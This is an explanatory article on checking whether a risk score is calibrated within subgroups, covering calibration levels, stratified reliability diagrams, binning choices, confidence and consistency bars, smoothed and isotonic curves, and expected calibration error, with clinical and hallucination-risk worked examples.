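# Checking whether a risk score is calibrated within subgroups

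## What it means for a risk score to be calibrated in a subgroup

A risk score is a model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability of a stated outcome, such as a patient having a heart attack within ten years or a chatbot inventing an answer to a question. A score is calibrated when its values match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of all cases with a score of 0.2 have the outcome. A score can be calibrated over a whole population and still be too high or too low in parts of it, so researchers also check calibration separately in subgroups, such as women past menopause or questions that leave out a needed detail.

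### Calibration, overall and in a stratum

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them (53%), slightly more often than forecast. No single one of these forecasts was wrong, because a 45% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Checking calibration therefore requires a group of similar forecasts, so that the stated probability can be compared with how often it rained.

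In symbols, let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and let S be the score. The score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(Y=1 | S=s) = s.

The left side is the share of cases with the outcome among those whose score is s. A stratum is a subgroup defined by a recorded feature, here called G: a patient's sex, say, or the presence of a certain kind of wording in a text. The score is calibrated in stratum g if, for every s,

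P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = s.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, defines calibration within groups by the same condition. Hu also notes a weaker version, which requires only that the outcome frequency at each score be equal across groups. Under the weaker version, a score of 0.3 may go with a frequency of 0.4, as long as it does so in every group.

If a score is calibrated in every stratum, and the strata together cover everybody, then it is calibrated overall. The frequency at score s in the whole population is an average of the frequencies in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the cases with that score. If the frequency in every stratum is s, the average is also s. But a score can be calibrated overall without being calibrated in every stratum, because errors in different strata can cancel out. *Beyond calibration* (2022) describes calibration as unable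 to detect individual errors that compensate for each other.

### Discrimination is a different property

A score can also be judged on its discrimination, the extent to which cases with the outcome receive higher scores than cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

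Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a disease. One model assigns a risk of 0.03 to each of the 20 and 0.01 to each of the other 80. It ranks the patients perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is very badly calibrated. Everyone with a score of 0.03 is ill, and the average predicted risk is 1.4% when the true rate is 20%. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 10% would treat nobody. A second model assigns 0.20 to all 100 patients. It is calibrated overall because exactly 20% of them are ill, but it doesn't help the doctor choose whom to treat. It is also miscalibrated in any subgroup where the disease rate is not 20%, which an overall calibration check cannot detect.

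Real models show milder forms of the same gap between ranking and calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for QRISK2-2011. Choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore lead to overtreatment.

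### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The statistician Ben Van Calster and his co-workers devised the scheme. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The test data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

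Mean calibration, the lowest level, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the observed rate. ADNEX missed it: there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities add up to. A second way to measure the same thing is the calibration intercept. It comes from a logistic regression, which works with log-odds, logit(s) = log(s/(1−s)), and fits

logit P(Y=1) = a + logit(s).

If a is positive, the score underpredicts (its risks are too low), and if a is negative, it overpredicts (its risks are too high). For ADNEX, a was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. If the shift were the same everywhere, a predicted risk of 10% would have meant a true risk of about 20%.

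Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the scores. The regression now has a second coefficient,

logit P(Y=1) = a + b·logit(s),

and b, the calibration slope, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, too high for the patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. A slope above 1 means that they huddle too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that includes 1, so the trouble lay in its level and hardly at all in its spread. A model of coronary artery disease that the 2019 article describes did worse on this count. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck its slope was 0.63: a difference of one unit in predicted log-odds went with a difference of only 0.63 in the log-odds of disease.

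(The signs are a trap. Fan, Pennello and colleagues (2025), in *Calzone*, a description of a calibration package from the US Food and Drug Administration, read a positive intercept as a sign of general overconfidence, and *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* also takes it to mean overestimated risk. With the regression written as above, the opposite is true.)

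Here, "calibrated" without a qualifier means moderately calibrated, which requires P(Y=1 | S=s) = s at every score s. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee this, because two coefficients cannot capture a curve that bends. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* recommends aiming for moderate calibration. It proves that decisions based on a moderately calibrated score have, at any threshold, at least as much net benefit as treating everybody or treating nobody. Net benefit rewards true positives and penalizes false positives. However, moderate calibration in the whole population does not guarantee this for each subgroup. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which a score is moderately calibrated overall but miscalibrated and harmful to decisions in each sex.

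Strong calibration, the top level of the hierarchy, requires the observed frequency to match the score for every combination of predictor values. If X denotes all of the model's inputs, the condition is P(Y=1 | X=x) = s(x) for every x. Van Calster and colleagues call this practically unachievable, and the paper that introduced the hierarchy calls it utopic.

One obstacle to strong calibration is that the model would have to be fully correct given its predictors, including every nonlinear effect and interaction. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks. In some scenarios, one predictor had a steeper effect in patients with a certain characteristic than in those without it. A regression that omits this interaction assigns the same risk to patients whose true risks differ. Adjusting the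 score afterward cannot separate these patients, because any adjustment based on the score alone treats equal scores the same way. In machine learning, this gap between moderate and strong calibration is called grouping loss.

The other obstacle is that there are too many combinations of predictor values to check. Twenty yes-or-no predictors make more than a million combinations. If age in days or a blood test is added, nearly every patient has a unique combination. A single patient's outcome is either 0 or 1, so it gives no frequency to compare with a predicted risk of 0.2. An ordinary data set therefore couldn't confirm that a score was strongly calibrated, even if it was.

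Models often miss even the lower levels of calibration. Ebrahim counted a model as weakly calibrated if its mean predicted risk was within 0.01 of the true value (0.003 for rare outcomes) and its intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their ideal values. When trained on 3,000 patients, a penalised logistic regression and two of the three pretrained neural networks in the study met this standard in 63% to 83% of samples when the outcome rate was 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% when it was 3%. The study's "strong" class only approximates strong calibration, because it limits how far the scores stray from the true risk at each score without checking combinations of predictors.

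Papers differ in how they describe the value of strong calibration. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* calls it desirable for talking with patients, though unrealistic. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports the view that it is neither achievable nor strictly desirable, and the 2019 article advises against aiming for it. These views can be reconciled. A patient would like a risk that is right for people exactly like her, but a developer who aims for this with a few hundred cases will add interactions that the data cannot support and make the predictions worse.

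### Where strata come in

Calibration within chosen subgroups lies between moderate and strong calibration. It requires the observed event frequency to match the predicted risk at each score within, say, two groups. This is stricter than moderate calibration but far less strict than strong calibration, which requires a match for every combination of predictors. Van Calster and colleagues describe checking subgroups as an intermediate approach and draw separate calibration plots for ADNEX by menopausal status.

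Strong calibration guarantees calibration in a subgroup only when the subgroup is defined by the model's predictors, and analysts often stratify by other features. Suppose a model uses age and tumour size, and patients at one hospital are sicker than patients elsewhere with the same age and tumour size. The score could be right on average for every combination of age and tumour size, which makes it strongly calibrated, and still be too low at that hospital.

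Strata can contain any kind of case, not only people, because the equation needs only a value of G for each case. In medicine, G is often an attribute of the patient. The malnutrition study checked its model by race and gender, as well as by hospital and by who pays for the care, and *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) checks predictions within each molecular subtype of the cancer. When the cases are texts, G can be a property of the text. A moderation team might separate comments that quote a slur from comments that do not, and *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) divides queries to a language model by whether a linguistic feature is Present or Absent. The arithmetic is the same, but the labels come from different sources. A patient's age is in the record, whereas a person or another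 model has to judge whether a question is vague, and a mistaken judgement puts the case in the wrong stratum.

### Two questions for a stratified check

People run these checks for two purposes, which are easy to run together.

One reason to check calibration in a subgroup is to find out whether users can trust the score for that subgroup. Doctors who use ADNEX often apply a threshold of 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. The threshold has that meaning only if women in the subgroup who score 10% have a 10% risk of malignancy. If women past menopause with that score had a 20% risk, surgeons would withhold the operation from some women just below the threshold whose true risk was above 10%. This could happen even if the score were well calibrated among all women.

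Calibration in a subgroup describes the group as a whole and does not guarantee that the score is right for each member. A score may be calibrated among women and among people over 65, yet be wrong for women over 65. Hu uses this point to dispute a common claim in the literature on algorithmic fairness, that scores calibrated within groups "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Every person belongs to many groups, and the claim would require calibration in all of them. Only a perfect predictor could achieve that, since for any other predictor one can define the group of cases it got wrong. (This is a stricter requirement than strong calibration, which considers only groups that can be identified from the score's input variables.) Hu's argument looks sound for individuals. It is less of a problem for a hospital that wants to know whether one threshold will serve all its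 patients past menopause, because that question is about a group.

The other purpose of the check is to find out whether a difference in predicted risk between subgroups is real. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 0.40 for queries with some feature and 0.25 for queries without it. If the outcome then occurs in 30% of the first group and 25% of the second, two-thirds of the predicted difference was the model's error. Watson and colleagues use the check this way, taking good calibration in both strata as evidence that shifts in predicted hallucination risk are meaningful and not artifacts of miscalibration.

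The two questions can have different answers. If the outcome had occurred in 50% of the queries in one stratum and 35% in the other, the model would have underpredicted in both, and nobody should take its scores at face value in either. Its predicted difference of 0.15 between the strata would still have been exactly right.

"Real" here means only that the outcome occurs more often in one stratum than in the other. This difference is predictive but need not be causal. For example, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards, and a well-calibrated score will reflect this, but that doesn't mean that moving a patient out of intensive care would lower the risk.

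## How a reliability diagram is drawn for each stratum

A reliability diagram plots how often an outcome occurred against how often the score predicted it would. An analyst who draws one for each stratum can see where on the scale the score is too high or too low for cases with a feature, and whether it is wrong in the same places for cases without it. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, argued that a reliable forecast should be reliable in every stratum as well as overall. When he grouped temperature forecasts by their expected error, those with a high expected error were particularly unreliable.

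### The procedure

1. Split the cases by the feature, for example into queries where it is Present and queries where it is Absent.
2. Sort the cases in each stratum by score.
3. Cut the sorted list into bins. Equal-mass bins all hold the same number of cases, while equal-width bins all cover the same stretch of the scale, such as 0 to 0.1.
4. For each bin, compute the mean score and the observed frequency, which is the share of cases that had the outcome.
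5. Plot one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Join the points of each stratum with a line, and add the diagonal on which the two quantities are equal.
6. Add a histogram of each stratum's scores underneath.

A bin's signed gap is its observed frequency minus its mean score. The gap is positive for points above the diagonal, where the score underpredicted, and negative for points below it, where the score overpredicted. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) plots the gap itself, which turns the diagonal into a horizontal line at zero. This makes small gaps easier to compare, especially when a plot has two curves.

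The histogram shows how many cases lie behind each point, since a point looks the same whether it represents ten cases or ten thousand. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting invented answers from language models, includes a detector with 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0. With bins a tenth wide, one point would represent about three quarters of the data, and a reader without a histogram would give it no more weight than the others. Some researchers vary the size of the points instead, as *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) does for models that predict when students drop out. With equal-mass bins, every point in a stratum represents the same number of cases, so the histogram mainly shows how the scores are spread within the wider bins.

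### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 2,000 queries for the risk that a chatbot will invent an answer. A certain feature is Present in 1,000 of them and Absent from the other 1,000. Five equal-mass bins per stratum then hold 200 queries each. (The last column is an error bar, explained below.)

| Stratum | Mean score | Observed frequency | Signed gap | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
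| Present | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 | 0.050 to 0.126 |
| Present | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.107 to 0.206 |
| Present | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.204 to 0.325 |
| Present | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.481 to 0.617 |
| Present | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.654 to 0.778 |
| Absent | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.008 to 0.050 |
| Absent | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.01 | 0.042 to 0.114 |
| Absent | 0.12 | 0.13 | +0.01 | 0.090 to 0.184 |
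| Absent | 0.25 | 0.28 | +0.03 | 0.222 to 0.346 |
| Absent | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.481 to 0.617 |

The Present curve starts slightly above the diagonal, touches it at 0.15, dips below it at 0.30 and rises above it at 0.50. It falls well below the diagonal for the 200 riskiest queries, where the model predicted 160 invented answers and there were 144. Over the whole stratum, the model predicted 360 and there were 352, so its average is nearly right even though its highest scores are too high.

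The Absent curve starts on the diagonal and moves away from it as the score increases. The gap is one percentage point at scores of 0.06 and 0.12, three points at 0.25 and five at 0.50. The model predicted 190 invented answers in this stratum and there were 210, a mild underprediction.

The curves should be compared at equal scores, not equal ranks. The top Absent and top Present bins have gaps of opposite sign, but their mean scores are 0.50 and 0.80, so they describe very different queries. The top Absent bin is better compared with the fourth Present bin, which also has a mean score of 0.50. The observed frequency is 0.55 in both, which suggests that a score of 0.50 carries the same risk with or without the feature. No Absent bin has a mean score near 0.80, so the diagram can't show whether the overprediction in the top Present bin is related to the feature. The model might overpredict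 for all queries with scores that high.

### Choices that change the picture

An analyst can cut the bins separately in each stratum, as in the example, or once on the pooled data. Separate cuts give every point in a stratum the same number of cases, but the two curves then have points at different scores. Pooled cuts give both strata the same bin edges but uneven counts. If the 2,000 queries above went into five pooled bins of 400, the top bin would hold roughly 300 Present queries and 100 Absent ones. Wide shared bins can also produce a gap between strata where none exists, because the two strata's cases may lie in different parts of the same bin. Published descriptions do not always make clear which method the researchers used. For example, Watson and colleagues report ten equal-mass bins, plotted separately for Present and Absent, which could describe either method.

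A grouping diagram is related to the stratified diagram and compares groups within shared bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes adding two points to each bin, one for each of two groups chosen using the model's inputs so that their accuracy differs as much as possible. The diagram can reveal errors that cancel out in the bin's average, but drawing it requires access to the inputs, and the groups may not match a feature that anyone wanted to check.

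Some diagrams plot each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's mean score. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a page from the US weather agency, uses bins of ten percentage points with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on. This does little harm when scores are spread evenly across each bin, but in a low-risk stratum they usually aren't. If the cases scored between 0 and 0.1 have a mean score and an observed frequency of 0.02, the score is right for them on average, but a point plotted at 0.05 would suggest that it overpredicts by three percentage points. Lane recommends the mean for this reason. Using the mean matters even more when comparing strata, because the distortion from bin centres differs between them and can look like a difference in calibration.

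The diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (2021), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan drew the diagram for 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams differ drastically, and the one with ten bins has a sharp spike caused by a thinly filled bin. Equal-mass bins avoid thin bins but do not remove the instability, particularly when many forecasts share the same value and a bin boundary falls on it.

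Equal-mass bins can also hide miscalibration. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) shows a model that appears well calibrated with equal-mass bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. This is probably because few of the model's scores lie in that range, so one or two equal-mass bins cover most of it. Within a wide bin, scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low, which puts the bin's point on the diagonal.

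More bins reduce this cancelling but make each point noisier. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, built an artificial population of 50,000 with a subgroup of 5,000. The subgroup has the outcome more often than the population at almost every score, but not in a narrow notch around 0.25. Ten bins blur the notch, while fifty equal-mass bins show it but make the curve so noisy that a reader could hardly distinguish the notch from chance.

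With m equal-mass bins and n cases, the variance of each point grows like m/n, while the squared error from lumping different scores together shrinks like 1/m². Dimitriadis and colleagues derive that the best m grows like the cube root of n, so a stratum eight times as large needs only about twice as many bins. This is a rough guide and doesn't give a starting number, so it is safest to redraw the diagram with a few different numbers of bins and distrust any feature of the curve that doesn't appear in every version.

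### Error bars and consistency bars

Even a perfectly calibrated score would produce points off the diagonal, because the outcomes in a bin of 200 cases vary by chance. One remedy is a confidence interval around each observed frequency. Lane's example diagram uses bars of one standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed frequency and n the number of cases in the bin. Such bars fail at the ends of the scale: if none of the 200 cases has the outcome, the bar has no length at all, as if the risk were known to be zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. Its limits are

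[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For no outcomes in 200 cases it runs from 0 to 0.019.

In the worked example, nine of the ten Wilson intervals include the mean score of their bin. The exception is the top Present bin, whose interval of 0.654 to 0.778 lies below 0.80. The lowest Present bin has a mean score of 0.05, at the edge of its interval. The upward drift of the Absent curve looks systematic, but neither a single point nor the total establishes it. The 210 invented answers exceed the predicted 190 by 20, which is less than twice the standard deviation of about 11 that the total would have if the score were calibrated.

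Consistency bars, proposed in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), show how much a bin's frequency could plausibly vary if the score were calibrated. The analyst resamples the cases with replacement, keeps their scores, and gives each case an artificial outcome that occurs with a probability equal to its score. Binning this sample yields one set of frequencies that could occur if the score were calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times and draw a bar from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the frequencies in each bin. When the scores within a bin are nearly equal, the binomial distribution gives almost the same bars without simulation.

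For the top Present bin, a calibrated score of 0.80 would produce between 149 and 171 outcomes in 200 cases about 95% of the time, which gives a bar from 0.745 to 0.855. The observed rate of 0.72, or 144 outcomes, falls below that bar. If the score were calibrated, a count that low or lower would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. This is fairly strong evidence of overprediction, but somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the bin is one of ten. Even with a calibrated score, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent 95% bars would exclude the observed rate.

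Consistency bars sit on the diagonal and test each stratum against perfect calibration. They don't directly test whether two strata differ from each other, so the confidence intervals are more useful for that comparison. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020), an earlier version of Tygert's paper, uses a cruder method that serves both purposes. It redraws the whole diagram for 20 random resamples and overlays the results as grey lines.

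All of these bars assume that the cases are independent. Rain on one day is related to rain on the day before, and *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) reports the concern that the usual intervals are too narrow for weather forecasts. The same concern applies to a stratum in which many comments come from one discussion, or many patients from one ward. An analyst can resample whole discussions or wards instead of single cases, which usually makes the bars wider.

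### Curves without bins

**Smoothing.** A smoothed reliability diagram estimates the outcome frequency at every score s from the cases nearby, giving the closest ones the most weight:

r(s) = Σ K((Sᵢ − s)/h)·Yᵢ / Σ K((Sᵢ − s)/h).

Here K is a bell-shaped weight function, and the bandwidth h controls how wide a range of scores counts as "nearby". *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes such curves as a recent replacement for hard bins. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses them for language models, with a fixed bandwidth of 0.05. It varies the line's width with the density of the scores and shows separate histograms for right and wrong answers.

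Smoothing removes the jumps at bin edges, but it requires choosing a bandwidth, just as binning requires choosing the number of bins. One bandwidth may not suit both strata. In the worked example, the lowest three Absent bins have mean scores of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, so a bandwidth of 0.05 would blend them together. The Present scores are spread widely enough to avoid this.

**Isotonic regression.** Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP, which has no settings to choose. It assumes only that the true outcome frequency never falls as the score rises, and it finds the curve that best fits the data under that condition. To find this curve, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the cases by score and starts with each outcome as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined average. For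 example, six cases with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.

The flat stretches of the resulting curve are the bins, and the data determine their number and position. For one of the rain forecasts for Niamey, which reports the share of 52 weather simulations that produced rain, the method assigns a frequency of 0.481 to every forecast between 21/52 and 42/52. This means it rained about half the time when the forecast chance of rain was anywhere from 40% to 81%.

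Two analysts with the same data will get the same CORP curve, which no binned diagram guarantees. Dimitriadis and colleagues ran simulations with between 128 and 8,192 cases, comparing CORP with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and with equal-mass bins whose number grew with the sample. CORP was the most accurate method except when the true curve was almost flat, where very small numbers of bins did slightly better. The method includes consistency bands around the diagonal and confidence bands around the curve. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) also names isotonic regression as a stable alternative to binning.

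CORP assumes that the curve never falls as the score rises. Over a whole population, a falling curve is usually an accident of the sample, but in a single stratum the decline might be real. For example, a model may have learned to treat long questions as risky when, among questions of one type, the long ones are safer. CORP would draw a flat line there and hide the decline. The ends of the curve should also be read with caution, because they can depend on very few cases. In the six-case example, the curve reaches 0 based on one case and 1 based on two.

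**Cumulative differences.** Tygert's method gives up the familiar picture entirely. For calibration in one stratum, sort its n cases by score and add up the differences between outcome and score as you go:

Cₖ = (1/n)·Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (Yⱼ − Sⱼ).

The next step is to plot Cₖ against k/n. Apart from random variation, the line is flat where the score is calibrated, climbs where the score underpredicts and falls where it overpredicts. The slope over any stretch equals the average signed gap there. In the worked example, the Absent line stays at 0 over the lowest fifth of cases and then climbs to 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.020. The Present line is at 0.008 after four fifths of cases and drops to −0.008 over the last fifth. Its slope there is −0.016/0.2 = −0.08, the gap in the top bin.

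The plot needs neither bins nor a bandwidth, and in Tygert's artificial population it shows the notch clearly with little noise. It also lets the reader test the whole curve at once. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the final height has standard deviation σ = √(ΣSⱼ(1−Sⱼ))/n, and the line's largest distance from zero should average at most about 1.25σ. A triangle of height 4σ at the origin shows the scale.

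The worked example also shows that the test can miss a large error that covers a small share of the cases. At the bin ends, the Present line is never more than about 0.6σ from zero and the Absent line never more than about 1.8σ, and neither distance is unusual. The test therefore misses the error in the top Present bin, which stood out in the binned diagram, because the error covers only a fifth of the cases and the line was above zero when it began. Readers also have to judge the line by its slope and ignore its height, which takes practice, because an error at low scores shifts the line at all higher scores.

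Another version compares two strata directly. Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, orders the cases of both groups together by score, averages neighbouring cases within each group, and accumulates the differences between the groups. For Present and Absent queries, this would show at which scores the outcome is more frequent in one stratum, but not whether the score is calibrated in either.

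### Features with many values

Age and query length don't divide cases into natural strata. An analyst can cut them into ranges, but a score that is too low at 40 and too high at 60 may look calibrated in a stratum that runs from 35 to 65. The variable-based calibration plot in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2023) puts the feature on the horizontal axis. It has two smoothed curves with 95% confidence bars, one for the model's actual error rate at each value of the feature and one for its predicted error rate. The vertical distance between the curves is the miscalibration at that value.

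One example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease from 70,000 patient records, 15,000 of which were kept for testing. After a standard recalibration, its reliability diagram follows the diagonal almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error (the average size of the gaps over the bins) of 0.74%. Plotting the same predictions against age shows that the model is underconfident by five percentage points or more for the youngest patients and substantially overconfident for older ones. At age 45, its accuracy was about 79% and its average confidence was 76%. The average gap over all ages is 2.04%, nearly three times the error computed from the scores alone.

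"Confidence" here means the probability that the model's yes-or-no verdict is correct, so underconfidence means that the risk was too high if the verdict is "no disease" and too low if it is "disease". For a risk score, it is simpler to plot the observed outcome frequency and the mean score against age.

The contrast can be much larger. Kelly and Smyth trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. After recalibration, its calibration error was 1.65% measured by score and 9.59% measured by age. It was overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and underconfident for everyone else. A model that predicts whether a restaurant or shop review is positive showed the reverse, with an error of 1.73% by score and 0.37% by review length, though it was still somewhat overconfident for very short reviews.

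Neither plot can replace the other. Kelly and Smyth prove that a two-class model can have almost no error by score but an average error of up to 25 percentage points by some feature. They also prove the reverse. The age plot averages over all scores at a given age, so one 45-year-old's overly high score cancels out another's overly low score. Of the four levels of calibration, the age plot checks mean calibration at each age but not moderate calibration.

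The plot also needs curves for both observed and predicted risk. Watson and colleagues divide their queries into 30 equal-mass bins by length and plot how often the model's answers were risky, separately for Present and Absent. This shows how the observed risk changes with length, but one would have to add the mean score in each bin to check whether the predicted risk changes in the same way.

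## What expected calibration error with equal-mass bins measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns a reliability diagram into one number, the average distance between its points and the diagonal. Let bin b hold n_b of a stratum's n cases, and let o_b be its observed frequency and p_b its mean score. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b/n)·|o_b − p_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins. The weights n_b/n give each bin influence in proportion to its cases, which, according to the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), makes the measure more stable and less prone to outliers. With K equal-mass bins every weight is 1/K, so the ECE is the plain mean of the absolute gaps. For the 2,000 queries in the worked example, that gives

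Present: (0.03 + 0.00 + 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.08)/5 = 0.04

Absent: (0.00 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05)/5 = 0.02.

On average, the score is off by four percentage points in a Present query's bin and by two in an Absent query's bin.

The ECE estimates the mean of |P(Y=1 | S) − S| over the whole population, so some researchers read the E as "estimated". Another version squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. This version is 0.048 for Present and 0.027 for Absent. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

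Many machine-learning papers compute ECE for a classifier's confidence in its prediction, so their formulas use accuracy instead of the observed frequency used above. Mixing the two conventions gives meaningless results. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) prints a formula that compares the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions with the mean score. In a bin of cases scored 0.02, of which 2% have the outcome, predicting "no" is right 98% of the time, so that formula would give a gap of 0.96 even though the bin is perfectly calibrated.

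### What the absolute value discards

Without the absolute value, the same average gives the mean signed gap, which is the stratum's outcome rate minus its mean score. It is −0.008 for Present and +0.02 for Absent. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of this gap. For Absent, the ECE equals the mean signed gap because no bin has a negative gap, so the whole error is underprediction. For Present, the ECE is five times the absolute value of the mean signed gap because the model underpredicts in some bins and overpredicts in others.

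Summing the positive and negative gaps separately recovers the direction of the errors. In the Present stratum, underprediction contributes 0.016 to the ECE and overprediction 0.024. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the mean signed gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the population error splits similarly into overconfidence and underconfidence, though these terms refer to confidence in the yes-or-no verdict, not to the predicted risk.

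ECE discards the sign of each bin's error, which matters most when someone compares strata. Suppose a score is 0.04 too low in every Present bin and 0.04 too high in every Absent bin. Both strata have an ECE of 0.04, and the predicted difference between them is 0.08 too small. If the score were instead 0.04 too low in every bin of both strata, both ECEs would still be 0.04, but the predicted difference would be correct.

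### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins matters most when scores cluster at one end of the scale, as they do when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model scores 1,000 comments for their risk of breaking a site's rules. It scores 900 below 0.1, 87 between 0.1 and 0.5, and 13 above 0.5, including one above 0.9.

Ten equal-width bins put 90% of the comments into the first bin and a single comment into the last. If that comment scored 0.95 and turns out to be harmless, the last bin has a gap of −0.95, but one comment is almost no evidence about the model. This gap adds less than 0.001 to the ECE because each bin is weighted by its share of the comments. The same weighting makes the ECE depend almost entirely on the first bin, which treats a comment with a risk of 0.001 the same as one with a risk of 0.09.

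Ten equal-mass bins hold 100 comments each. Nine of them divide the scores below 0.1, which gives a detailed picture of the safe comments. The tenth covers scores from 0.1 to 1. Suppose the scores in that bin predict 19 violations among the 87 middling comments and 9 among the 13 riskiest, but moderators find 23 among the middling comments and 5 among the riskiest. The predicted and observed totals are both 28, so the bin's gap is zero. Yet for the 13 riskiest comments, which the site is most likely to remove, the model predicted a violation rate of 69% when the true rate was 38%.

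An analyst can keep the equal-mass bins but split the top one at the score threshold for action, here 0.5. The two new bins have unequal weights, so the ECE needs the general formula, and together they contribute (4 + 4)/1,000 = 0.008. Their contribution is still small despite the large error among the riskiest comments, because those comments are only 1.3% of the total.

For the average error, the evidence favours equal-mass bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested both kinds in simulations where they knew the true error. They took the outputs of ten image classifiers, fitted a smooth distribution to the scores and a smooth curve to the relation between score and accuracy, and drew 1,000 artificial data sets from each fit. The difference between the average ECE and the true error is the bias. In their comparison with 15 bins,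 equal-mass bins had the smaller bias on all three image collections, across a range of sample sizes. (Their calibration error is the version that squares the gaps.)

The advantage of equal-mass bins was largest where the scores were most tightly clustered. These classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and left too few in each of the others for the observed frequency to be a good estimate. Risk scores for a rare outcome cause the same problem because they cluster near 0.

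Berta and colleagues reached a compatible result with different data. For each of 176 two-class models of tabular data, they learned a calibration curve from the model's real results and drew new outcomes from that curve, so the true calibration error was known. ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default version of their own, much more elaborate estimator, while ECE with 15 equal-width bins was significantly less accurate than that estimator. Many of the models were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so this is weaker evidence about badly calibrated scores.

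### How many bins

There is no agreed number of bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, note that researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20. The choice can noticeably change the ECE. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured three kinds of confidence on the same 842 questions with equal-width bins. Going from 10 bins to 15 raised the ECE from 0.034 to 0.050 for one kind and by less than 0.005 for the other two.

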